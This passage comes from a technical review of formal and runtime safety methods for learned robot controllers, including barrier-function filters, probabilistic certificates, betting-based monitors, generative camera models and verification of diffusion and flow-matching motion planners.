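The QP is always feasible because the machine can keep following its current plan. To do so, it applies the action the plan prescribes for this moment, keeps θ fixed, and increases γ by one second per second. The new path is then the remainder of the old one. Its smallest margin cannot be lower than before, and its end point is the same, so all the constraints hold. The QP usually has a better solution too. Without γ, the path would always have to reach T seconds ahead, and there would be no guarantee that the plan could be extended safely.

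If γ reaches T, the plan has run out, but the machine is in the backup set and the backup controller takes over. The algorithm has no built-in way to return from backup control. Safari and Hoagg describe a second QP for building a new plan while keeping the machine in the backup set, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. Their simulations suggest that γ rarely reaches T.

The direct method of computing the gradients in step 2 integrates n(n + d + 1) differential equations for n state variables and d plan parameters, which is 636 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a 40-parameter plan. Safari and Hoagg instead integrate backwards along the path, which takes n equations per gradient however long the plan is. Their method usually needs three gradients, which means 36 equations for the quadrotor, and the three sets can run in parallel.

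They tested the method on a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways, in a dense field of obstacles. Over 100 trials, they compared it with nonlinear model predictive control, which optimises a whole trajectory at every step, and with two CBF filters attached to a conventional planner. The predicted-flow method reached the goal most often, had no safety violations, and took the least computing time. If the trials were independent, 100 without a violation only support a violation rate below 3%, so the stronger assurance has to come from the proof.

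That proof assumes exact equations of motion, an exact state, a known backup set and a safe plan at the start. It also treats time as continuous, whereas the program checks the path at a finite number of instants and holds each action for a short interval. Safari and Hoagg acknowledge that disturbances, model errors and sampling can push the machine out of the certified set. The QP may still have a solution there, and if it doesn't, they use slack variables. If a learned model replaced the equations, its prediction error would accumulate along the path, and the constraints contain no margin for it.

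### Where the bound 1 − p/q comes from

Under random disturbances such as gusts, there may be no action that is safe in every case, so the certificate has to bound the probability of becoming unsafe. The standard tool is a nonnegative function v of the state that is at least 1 on the unsafe states and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. If each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the average of v over all runs never exceeds its starting value, v(x₀). Since v is at least 1 on the stopped runs and at least 0 on the rest, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most v(x₀).

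This number is fixed before the run starts. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, update it as measurements arrive. Each measurement says that the state lay in some set O at a certain time. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(safe | measurements) = 1 − P(measurements and later unsafe) / P(measurements).

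Neither probability on the right is easy to compute exactly. But if p is an upper bound on the numerator and q a lower bound on the denominator, the fraction is at most p/q, so the probability of safety is at least 1 − p/q.

Suppose the offline certificate guarantees that a robot stays safe with probability at least 90%, and a sensor then reports which half of a room the robot is in. If at least 40% of all runs give the reading "left" and at most 2% of all runs give it and later become unsafe, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe rises to 1 − 0.02/0.4 = 95% after that reading. If at least 60% of all runs give "right" and at most 8% give it and later become unsafe, the bound falls to 1 − 0.08/0.6, or about 87%, after that reading.

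To find q, the algorithm gives every state the value 1 just after the last measurement and works backwards in time. The value of a state is the average value of its possible successors, or zero if the state contradicts a measurement made at that time. At the first time step, a state's value is the probability that a run starting there produces all the measurements, and q is the lowest such value over the permitted starting states. The algorithm calculates p the same way, but starts from v instead of 1 and takes the highest value at the end. Only v needs to be computed offline, by sum-of-squares programming.

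Both calculations leave out runs that have already become unsafe, because Feng and colleagues assume that the system would detect this at once. They also assume that the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances are known.

They used a laptop to test the method on nine polynomial systems with one to three state variables. Some systems had to stay safe, while others had to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The offline step took 0.8 to 15 seconds. An update took at most 0.05 seconds with two measurements and 0.2 to 5.6 seconds with five. Selected results show how the bounds moved.

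| System | Offline time (s) | Bound without measurements | Bound after five | Time with five (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator | 1.49 | 0.436 | 0.873 | 0.62 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, unsafe from 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.343 | 0.227 | 0.23 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, unsafe from 0.4 | 1.78 | 0.158 | 0.567 | 0.21 |
| Duffing-type oscillator, must reach a target | 1.60 | 0.357 | 0.087 | 3.72 |
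| Lotka system, three variables | 14.96 | 0.504 | 0.963 | 5.62 |

The bound can fall because the measurements revealed danger or because p and q have become loose. Long sequences of measurements are improbable even when nothing is wrong, so q shrinks as measurements accumulate. If q is 0.001, an error of only 0.0005 in p lowers the bound by 50 percentage points.

Computation time is also a problem, because every update works back to the start of the run. For the Duffing-type oscillator, the update at the fifth measurement took longer than the whole offline step. Feng and colleagues describe the updates as fast enough for real-time use, which seems right for two measurements but not for a controller that acts ten times a second and keeps collecting them. The result is also only a probability, and they leave using it to choose a safer action for future work.

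### Testing a certificate by betting against it

If the wind is stronger than the assumed distribution allows, both p and q are wrong, and the calculation would not reveal it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests during operation whether a certificate still fits the machine and does not need a model.

The certificate is a learned function B with the same three properties as v. If these properties hold, a run from x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). The property to test is that B does not rise on average, because this depends on the real dynamics.

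The monitor keeps a score M that starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's capital. At each step it stakes part of the capital on B going up:

M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 + λ(t) · [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))]).

The stake λ depends only on what has happened so far. It grows when B has recently been rising and is zero when B has been falling. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so M does not rise on average either, however the stakes are chosen. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

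"Anytime-valid" means that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the entire run, even though the monitor checks after every step and an operator may stop the run at any moment. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated on 400 independent batches of data, would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm. But the guarantee applies to each run separately, so a thousand runs with a valid certificate could still produce about 50 false alarms. The 5% can be spread over all the runs, but this raises the threshold and delays each alarm.

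### How long a failure can go unnoticed

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed alarms. Cao and colleagues give no bound on the detection delay, and a certificate that is wrong only in states the machine never visits will not trigger an alarm.

A dangerous run can go undetected because the betting rule caps the stake at 1/B to keep the score from becoming negative. If B climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1, the score can grow at most fivefold, far short of 20. This limit is statistically reasonable, since a certificate with B(x₀) = 0.2 allows one run in five to become unsafe and a single bad run is weak evidence against it, but it leaves people near the machine with little protection during such a run.

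Cao and colleagues first ran two systems with valid certificates, from 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs each. With the constant threshold of 20, the worst starting state had false alarms in 0.9% of its runs. They then tested two invalid certificates:

- For an oscillator, they added a disturbance from step 100 onwards. With a stricter threshold early in the run, 47% of runs raised an alarm, although no run ever left the safe set.
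- For a system with a neural certificate that was wrong from the start, the score needed about 300 steps to reach 20, or 30 seconds of simulated time. With runs of only 100 steps, the monitor never raised an alarm. In runs of 400 steps, 43% left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

So an alarm does not mean that the machine is about to become unsafe, and silence does not mean that it is safe.

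They also monitored π₀.₅, a vision-language-action policy, on three simulated tasks with a robot arm. The safe set was a box around the workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and recorded 180 faulty runs. Evaluating B and updating the score took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The arm stopped and locked its brakes when the monitor raised an alarm. The results depended heavily on the threshold.

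| Threshold over 300 steps | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the box |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Starts at 546, falls to 10 | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts at 3.7, rises to 10 | 27% | 10.6% |

The best result, 19 unsafe runs instead of 83, therefore comes from a setting that gives up the 10% guarantee. No fault-free run raised an alarm in this test. In one run with the 180° fault, the alarm came at step 154, and without it the arm would have left the box at step 206. In other runs the arm left the box after 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

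Stopping leaves the task unfinished, and only 5.6% of the faulty runs completed theirs. When Cao and colleagues used the collected runs to correct the policy's actions, the completion rate rose to 56% and the share of unsafe runs fell to 0.6%.

### For and against waiting until run time

Runtime methods are most attractive where offline verification is infeasible. No verifier can check a fine grid over a quadrotor's 12 state variables, but the predicted-flow method needs only a few dozen equations per step. Runtime methods can also use information that nobody had in advance, such as the position of a parked truck.

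Safety certificates computed while the system runs may reveal a problem only when the machine is already in it. If an offline verifier finds a state with no safe action, the engineers can retrain the network, but if a quadratic program has no solution while a car is moving at 10 m/s, the car may hit a wall. Ruling this out still requires an offline proof that the machine can stay in its backup set. That proof is easier than one for the whole state space because the backup set can be small. A robot arm may only need to stand still with its brakes locked. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre such as a holding circle, which needs its own proof that accounts for wind and other traffic.

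Errors in the model and the state estimate also affect runtime methods. An offline proof depends on the model too, but a filter also needs a correct state estimate at every step. If the policy and the filter get their distance estimate from the same camera network, one wrong estimate can cause the policy to propose a dangerous action and the filter to fail to correct it.

Unlike an offline verifier, a filter must finish computing before the next action is due. If the solver in the predicted-flow method is late, the machine can continue with its previous plan, which is still safe under the model and ends in the backup set. An ordinary CBF filter has no such plan, so if it is late, the machine must either repeat the last action or apply the network's unfiltered action, and neither has a certificate for the new state.

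## A camera in the loop: replacing the image source with a generative model

A safety filter needs an estimate of the state, and on many machines that estimate comes from a camera. Verifying the whole loop, camera included, requires the set of images the camera can produce in each state, and nobody knows how to write that set down. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Those images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there was still no established way to model them mathematically.

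A box that bounds each pixel value separately does not help. For example, a camera might produce greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels that show a white vertical stripe, one pixel wide, on a black background. The stripe can be in any of the 16 columns, so there are 16 possible images. Each pixel is white in one of them and black in the others, so the smallest box around the 16 images contains every greyscale image of that size, including pure noise, and no controller is safe on all of them.

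Many verification studies take a single image and let each pixel change slightly. This covers sensor noise but misses skid marks and changes in lighting.

A short program can generate the 16 images exactly from one number, the stripe's position. Nobody can write such a program for a real runway or road, but a network can learn to approximate one.

### An aircraft on a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a verification method. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) The test case is a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The state is the plane's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from an 8-by-16-pixel image, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

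To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from the training images, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. This generator receives the state and two latent variables, numbers with no preset meaning that account for differences between images taken in the same state. These differences come from the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is in view.

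Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The verifier divides the two state variables into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounds the steering angle in each cell over all latent values, and computes which cells the aircraft can reach next. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error provably stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and heads within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

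These were the first answers of their kind, and they hold for the images that the generator can produce, including any that the camera never would, which only make the proof harder. The proof does not cover camera images that the generator cannot produce, so Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can produce. This comparison showed that a second generator had lost much of the centreline, but it can only find gaps relative to the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers also restricted the latent variables to the range ±0.8, because values near ±1 gave images with artefacts. This removed 36% of the latent square, so the proof depends on this choice too.

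The bounds were also loose. Suppose a controller turns by u = −0.5θ when the heading error θ lies between −1 and 1. The next heading error is 0.5θ, which lies within ±0.5. If the verifier first bounds u by ±0.5 and then adds it to θ as if the two were unrelated, it gets ±1.5, so a controller that steers back to the centre appears to steer away from it. Cai and colleagues avoid this by putting the equations of motion into the same network. They also join several steps into one long graph. The final set from the earlier taxiing method was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency-braking task with 24 times as many pixel values, their method could prove some states safe, while the earlier method could not prove any.

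### What a latent variable costs

The verifier has to allow for every latent value at every step, as if an opponent chose the worst image each time. Suppose the latent variables can shift a car's braking by 1 m/s² in either direction. After 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, the speed may be off by 2 m/s and the position by about 2 metres, unless the controller corrects for it. This happens even when the starting state is known exactly, so splitting the starting set into smaller cells cannot remove the uncertainty.

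Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, conclude that latent variables harm verification, and drop them. Their deterministic world model maps each state to exactly one image. One state then leads to one image, one action and one next state, so the true reachable set shrinks to a point as the starting cell shrinks. (In this use, the "world model" only replaces the camera. Ordinary equations still predict the motion.)

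The model is a small decoder. Three fully connected layers turn two state variables into three 12 by 12 grids of numbers. Three more layers each double the resolution, producing a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels.

Two numbers cannot reproduce 9,216 pixels perfectly, so the training concentrates on the pixels that matter to the controller. Geng and colleagues cover one small patch of a real image at a time and record how much the controller's action changes. Pixels in patches with a large effect get a high weight in the reconstruction error. A second term penalises the squared difference between the action on the generated image and the action on the real one:

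L = (weighted pixel error) + λ · |C(Î) − C(I)|²,

where C is the controller, I the real image and Î the generated one.

On MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, adding the second term reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The deviation between simulated and real runs fell from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range. Geng and colleagues use λ = 0.1. At λ = 100 the images became 2.8 to 10.8 times less accurate, yet the runs still matched well, because the model had learned to produce images that led this particular controller to nearly the same actions as real ones. The action term therefore also makes the model specific to its controller, and anyone who retrains the controller should at least measure the action error again.

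### Reachable sets through 9,216 pixels

For each cell of starting states, the verifier carries linear bounds through the decoder and the controller to get a range of actions, then applies the equations of motion with interval arithmetic to bound the next states. It repeats this for 20 steps, which cover 0.4 seconds for a pole balancing on a cart (CartPole), 1 second for a pendulum and 2 seconds for a braking car in the CARLA driving simulator. The sets of states for all the steps form a tube, from which the verifier computes an interval for the margin by which a run satisfies the property. The cell is settled if the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

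Geng and colleagues ran this calculation on ten starting boxes per task, once with their model and once with a GAN that has two latent variables.

| Task | Margin interval, GAN | Margin interval, deterministic | Tube area, GAN relative to deterministic | Deviation from real runs, GAN | Deviation, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 637 times | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 0.322 | 0.173 | 2.0 times | 3.52% | 0.07% |
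| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 4.9 times | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.477 | 5.6 times | 5.26% | 4.45% |

The GAN's tube stayed wide even for boxes 1% as wide as the full starting set, as expected from the argument about latent variables. But the GAN also imitated the camera less accurately, with 3 to 17 times the pixel error, so the latent variables may not explain the whole gap. The comparison does not include a GAN with its latent variables fixed at one value, which would have separated the two effects.

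Even without latent variables, most of the excess width comes from the images. Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of it, depending on the task, to the bounds on the decoder and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. Tighter bounds exist but take far longer to compute. For the braking car, the default method gave an average margin interval of 0.624 in under 2 seconds per box, while a method based on star sets (a relative of zonotopes) gave 0.205 in 149 seconds. Covering a whole starting set takes thousands of boxes, so Geng and colleagues kept the faster method and worked on choosing where to divide the set.

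A cell can stay undecided because it contains both good and bad starting states, or because its bounds are too loose. In the first case, a statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulated runs suggests where the border lies. In the second, the algorithm tries a cut along each variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and chooses the cut whose two runs differ most in the controller's actions. This detects variables that affect later images but do not show in the current one, such as the cart's velocity. A rule based only on how the current action responds to each variable never cut along velocity, and left 86% of CartPole's four-dimensional starting set undecided after 800 seconds. The new rule left 8%. The algorithm uses the simulations only to choose cuts, so errors in them cannot produce a false proof.

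The braking car was harder to verify. When brake strength was also unknown, 56% of the starting set was still undecided after 800 seconds, although that set spans only 2 metres of distance and 0.4 m/s of speed.

### From the generated run to the real one

All these certificates hold for the loop with the generated camera. Geng and colleagues measured how far real and generated runs drift apart, but they leave a statistical bound on that drift to future work. Conformal prediction is a natural way to get one:

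1. Draw starting states at random, and run the loop from each of them twice, once with the real camera and once with the generated one.
2. Score each pair by the largest distance between the two runs at any step.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the bound, as for the camera that overestimated distances.
4. Enlarge the reachable set at every step by this bound, and check the property again.

A new real run then stays inside the enlarged tube with the chosen probability. Suppose the bound for the braking car is 0.3 metres. The property requires the car to stop between 0 and 3.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, so the generated run must now stop between 0.3 and 3.2 metres. Cells that passed narrowly are no longer certified.

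The existing measurements would not support a strong claim. They compare runs from 20 starting states, which is too few for a 99% bound, and a 95% bound would be the largest of the 20 scores. The published percentages are averages over each run, but the tube has to cover the error at the worst step. For the braking car, the "real" camera was a stored set of simulator frames, and the program picked the frame recorded at the distance closest to the car's current one.

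Because the guarantee is an average, the calibration runs should also start only in cells that the verifier proved safe. Otherwise the runs that break the bound could be concentrated in those cells.

### Sunlight as an input

Dropping the latent variables has a drawback that the table does not show. If the model produces one image per state, the proof covers only one lighting condition and one appearance of the road. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such a model "has no variation to bound". Their model keeps latent variables but gives them a physical meaning. For the braking car, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. It scales and shifts the brightness of each colour channel and of the layer before it, while the state determines the geometry. Multiplying the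 sun-dependent scale by the state-dependent values requires a McCormick relaxation, like the one for gradients of neural barrier functions. Existing verifiers can bound everything else.

The model has 28,591 parameters and produces colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues trained it on simulated drives without using the controller's actions in the loss, so the model is not fitted to a particular controller. They then checked 10,000 cells covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, over 11.9 seconds at 20 decisions per second. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the greyscale GAN from Cai and colleagues.

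| Image source | Verification by | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Sun-height model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not reached yet. Most of the new proofs combine bounds carried forwards from the start with bounds carried backwards from a collision. Most of the collisions are unavoidable, so they provide little information about the network. Full braking decelerates this car at 7.93 m/s², so by the stopping-distance formula it cannot avoid a collision from about 31% of the region, regardless of the camera image.

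The GAN result shows that verification can succeed with latent variables. However, that GAN's four latent variables range only over ±0.01, compared with ±0.8 in three of Geng and colleagues' four tasks, and nobody can say what weather ±0.01 corresponds to. An engineer can, however, compare a range of sun heights with the conditions on a road. The analysis even lets the sun jump to any height 20 times a second, which is more than any real drive requires and probably makes some proofs fail.

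1,043 GPU-hours is 43 days on one card, which is a concern for a problem with two state variables. The choice of network also matters. The colour result uses a convolutional network to read the distance from the image. An attention network with 1.73 million parameters is more than twice as accurate, but the procedure proved only 10 cells with it in 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the convolutional network.

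### Glare

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. The typical pixel error was 12% of the full brightness range on unseen frames from the same simulated town as the training data.

Suppose low sun reflects off a wet road and whites out the lower half of the image, where the stopped car is. The deterministic model never produces such an image. The sun-height model includes low sun, but it learned the effect from simulated frames. It also works by changing the brightness of whole channels, so it has no direct way to draw a white patch that moves with the viewing angle. Engineers could add the reflection as another latent variable, but they would need matching training images and would have more inputs to bound. They could treat a dirty lens or a plastic bag on the windscreen the same way, but only if they anticipated it.

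A conformal bound reflects everything that happened during calibration, including effects nobody foresaw. But if glare spoils one drive in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 99 calibration drives include no example of it. A 99% bound may still be valid in that case, because it allows one failure in a hundred. The bound's guarantee does not apply on a coast where glare is more common than it was during calibration.

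## A generative motion planner: verifying the tracking controller instead of the planner

Generative networks can produce a robot's plan as well as its camera images. A motion planner takes the current state and a goal, and returns a reference trajectory, a list of states (waypoints) for the robot to pass through. A generative planner learns to do this from demonstrations. If half the demonstrators steered left around a tree and half steered right, a network that minimises its average error would return the average of the two paths, which leads into the tree. A generative planner instead turns random numbers into one path or the other.

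### From noise to a path

To train a diffusion planner, engineers add random noise to demonstrated trajectories in many small steps, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a plan, the program starts with random numbers for every state in the trajectory and applies the network repeatedly, often adding a little fresh noise each time, until a clean trajectory remains. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the robot then takes one step along the trajectory and plans again from the new state. Planning time counts the states along the trajectory, and sampling time counts the rounds of denoising.

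Flow matching replaces the denoising steps with a learned velocity. Training mixes noise τ₀ with a demonstration τ₁ to get τₜ = (1 − t)τ₀ + tτ₁, where t is a sampling time between 0 and 1. Given τₜ and t, the network learns to output τ₁ − τ₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To make a plan, the program starts from noise and follows the network's velocity in small steps. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) uses this method because it can produce a good path in a few steps, or even one.

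For the tree, let the plan be a single number y, the sideways position when the robot passes it. The demonstrations are at −1 and 1, equally often, and the tree covers everything from −0.5 to 0.5. If the noise is standard normal, the velocity with the smallest possible training error is

v = (m − y)/(1 − t), with m = tanh(ty/(1 − t)²),

where m is the average of the demonstrations that could have led to y at time t. At t = 0 the noise says nothing about the side, so m = 0 and v = −y. A planner that takes one big step therefore always lands at 0, in the middle of the tree. With two steps, noise z ends up at tanh(z), so z = 2 gives a safe 0.96 and z = 0.1 gives a collision. The share of noise values that hit the tree is 42% with two steps, 4% with four and about one in 1,500 with eight.

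### Why a verifier cannot check the planner directly

More steps make the collisions rarer but cannot remove them. The output of a continuous network, applied finitely many times, varies continuously with the noise. Some noise values give outputs left of the tree and others give outputs right of it, so some value in between must give an output inside the tree. The same holds for whole paths with a fixed start and goal, unless neighbouring waypoints are far enough apart for the tree to fit between them. So a planner of this kind that uses both routes is unsafe for some noise values, and no verifier can prove it safe for all of them.

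A high average safety rate doesn't help much either. The eight-step planner's plans are safe more than 99.9% of the time, but a robot that makes ten plans a second would still produce a collision course every two and a half minutes on average.

Excluding the bad noise values would leave a true statement, but proving it would take far too much computation. A plan with 385 states of four numbers each starts from 1,540 random numbers, and a diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise in 256 rounds uses almost 400,000 in total. The verifier would also have to bound the network's output in every round, and the bounds would loosen each time, as they do when a learned dynamics model predicts many steps ahead.

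Network size is another obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports that verification tools scale only to a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often contain millions. This limit applies to closed loops over many steps. The annual verifier competition includes much larger networks, but its tools evaluate them only once. When Nath, Yin and Chou bounded a planner with three layers of 256 units in one test, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) avoids the problem by using a much smaller flow-matching network.

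### Certified local stabilization

Nath and colleagues need to prove only that the robot can safely follow the planner's trajectory, so they leave the planner itself unverified. Once produced, the trajectory is a fixed list of numbers, and the proof does not have to account for the planner's noise or its millions of parameters.

1. Sample a reference trajectory from the planner, and discard it if it touches an obstacle or misses the goal.
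2. Let a small tracking network compute the robot's commands from the differences between the current state and the next few reference states. One such network serves all references.
3. Join 100 steps of dynamics and tracking controller into one computation graph, and use linear bound propagation to compute a box around all reachable states at each step. The inputs are a box of starting states and a box of disturbances.
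4. If every box lies in the safe set and the final one lies in the goal region, store the reference in a library.
5. During operation, ask the planner for a new trajectory, find the stored reference closest to it, and track the stored one.

The robot never executes the planner's latest output, so a bad sample can lead to an odd choice from the library but not to an uncertified motion.

Feedback keeps the boxes small. Suppose a robot starts up to 0.5 metres from its reference, and gusts push it by up to 0.05 metres per step. If it replays a fixed list of commands, the error can reach 0.5 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.5 metres after 100 steps. If a controller removes a fifth of the error at each step, the bound falls towards 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 metres. The controller also handles plans that the robot cannot follow exactly, because the boxes include the resulting deviation.

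Nath and colleagues tested the method on a unicycle (a simple model of a wheeled robot) and on quadcopters, using diffusion, flow-matching and other learned planners. For some tests, they replaced the equations of motion with a learned network with three layers of 64 units.

| Robot | State variables | Dynamics | Controller's hidden layers | Starting positions | Time to bound (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
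| Unicycle | 4 | equations | 2 of 8 | ±1.5 | 101 |
| Unicycle | 4 | learned | 2 of 8 | ±1.5 | 52 |
| Quadcopter in a plane | 6 | equations | 2 of 8 | ±0.15 m | 123 |
| Quadcopter in a plane | 6 | learned | 2 of 16 | ±0.05 m | 60 |
| Quadcopter in space | 12 | equations | 2 of 8 | ±0.1 m | 2,153 |

The last proof took 36 minutes to compute for five seconds of flight. In all these tests, only the starting position varies, while the starting speed and orientation are fixed. The proof therefore doesn't cover a quadcopter that starts with a slight tilt, so the result for 12 state variables is less general than it sounds.

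### Safety with and without the library

In one test of how much the method helps, the planar quadcopter executed new plans, first without feedback and then with the tracking controller. In a similar test, a vision-language model planned paths for the unicycle around circular obstacles.

| Planner | Plans | Safe without feedback | Safe with tracking | Stored references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100%, proved |
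| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100%, proved |
| Vision-language model | 50 | – | 16% | 100%, proved |

The stored references include only selected plans, so their 100% score does not cover all the original plans. Tracking alone removed about three quarters of the diffusion planner's failures and about 40% of the flow-matching planner's. Discarding unsuitable plans removed the rest, including most of the vision-language model's failures.

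Nath and colleagues also compared their method with a neural CBF that nobody had verified. It kept only 46.4% of 1,000 unicycle runs safe.

In another test, a million simulations of a quadcopter tracking one reference produced seven collisions. At that rate, a tester who runs 10,000 simulations has a 93% chance of seeing none. The method would have rejected this reference because the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle. The evidence of danger is the seven simulated collisions, since the boxes over-approximate where the quadcopter can go and could overlap the obstacle even if no collision were possible. Nath and colleagues' claim that the overlap certifies the potential for a collision is therefore a little too strong.

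The hardware test used a small robot with two driven wheels. Its planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that returned waypoints from a picture of the scene and a written instruction, so the test didn't cover diffusion or flow-matching planners. In one task the robot had to avoid all the food and drink on the floor, and in the other it had to drive over a burger and avoid everything else. It stayed inside the computed boxes in both tasks. The tracking controller had never trained on plans from a language model, but this doesn't weaken the proof, because each reference is checked separately.

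### What the proof covers and what it leaves out

For each stored reference, the proof shows that the robot is in the safe set at all 100 steps and in the goal region at the end, from every state in the starting box and under every sequence of disturbances within the stated limits. The proof does not cover the motion between steps or after step 100, and it holds for the real robot only if the disturbance limits also cover the model's errors.

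The robot loses much of the planner's flexibility. If the planner responds to a new instruction with a route unlike any in the library, the robot still tracks the nearest stored route, which may be safe but fail to carry out the instruction. Nath and colleagues prove that, for dynamics without disturbances, a larger library reduces this problem. If the planner has probability p of producing a reference sufficiently close to the desired one, ln(1/α)/p samples are enough to include such a reference with probability 1 − α, provided all references that close pass verification. With p = 5% and α = 5%, that is 60 samples. At 36 minutes each, the quadcopter with 12 state variables would need a day and a half of computing, although several references can be processed in parallel.

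New obstacles are less of a problem if the robot knows where they are. The boxes depend on the reference and the dynamics but not on the obstacles, so a program can check a whole library of stored routes against a new map in about 0.12 seconds. If every stored route is blocked, the robot has to wait for a new proof. An obstacle missing from the map has no effect on the choice of route.

### Barrier conditions during sampling

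The main alternative changes how the planner generates a trajectory. The method of Xiao and colleagues, also called SafeDiffuser, applies the CBF condition in sampling time. It treats each waypoint x as a point that moves freely from its noisy initial position to its final one, at a velocity u. The denoising network proposes a velocity, and a quadratic program finds the closest u that satisfies

∇b(x)·u ≥ −α(b(x)),

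where b ≥ 0 marks the safe waypoints. The program is almost the same as in an ordinary safety filter, but here u moves a number in the computer's memory. No brake or motor limits it, so a solution is much easier to find.

The waypoints start as noise, often inside obstacles. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, object that barrier functions assume a safe start. Xiao and colleagues' proof covers unsafe starts, but with a linear α it only gives exponential convergence, so if a waypoint starts at b = −2, b may approach zero without reaching it. In Xiao and colleagues' maze tests, the worst values were less than a millionth below zero, which they attribute to numerical error or to effects between samples.

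Later methods are designed to get every waypoint across the boundary before sampling ends. Dai and colleagues let the correction grow without limit towards the end of sampling, but their definition of a valid barrier already requires safe final waypoints, so they partly assume what they prove. Yang and colleagues use a correction proportional to |b − δ|^ρ, with ρ below 1 and a small margin δ, which reaches the boundary in finite time. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a waypoint starting at b = −2 reaches the boundary within 2.84/ε, where ε is the strength of the correction. Sampling lasts one unit of time, so any ε above 2.84 is enough.

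*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) starts with a set large enough to contain the noise and shrinks it to the safe set as sampling proceeds. Because the computer generates the noise, the correction can take each random draw into account before it acts, which a controller cannot do with real gusts.

Pushing each waypoint out of an obstacle separately can break the path. If a plan crosses a tree, the correction may move some waypoints to the left of it and their neighbours to the right. Each waypoint is then safe, but the path between them passes through the tree. Yang and colleagues call a jump above a chosen length a local trap, and found one in 69% to 100% of the maze paths from three versions of SafeDiffuser. Their own method generates a complete path without constraints and then corrects it, and it had no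 traps in 100 trials. With four correction steps, it took 0.157 seconds per path, compared with 10 seconds for SafeDiffuser. *DiRecT* (2026) goes further and constrains only the final trajectory, on the grounds that even the relaxed versions of SafeDiffuser restrict denoising unnecessarily.

### Safe waypoints and unsafe motion

Suppose the car is again 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and a planner proposes distances of 12, 2, 1 and 1 metres, one second apart. Every waypoint is in front of the wall, so the plan passes with b = d. But a car that coasts to the 2-metre mark still needs 10 metres to stop. The function b = d − v²/10 would catch the error only if the plan's speeds were consistent with its positions and with what the car's brakes can do, and the condition on u in sampling time doesn't enforce that. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control.

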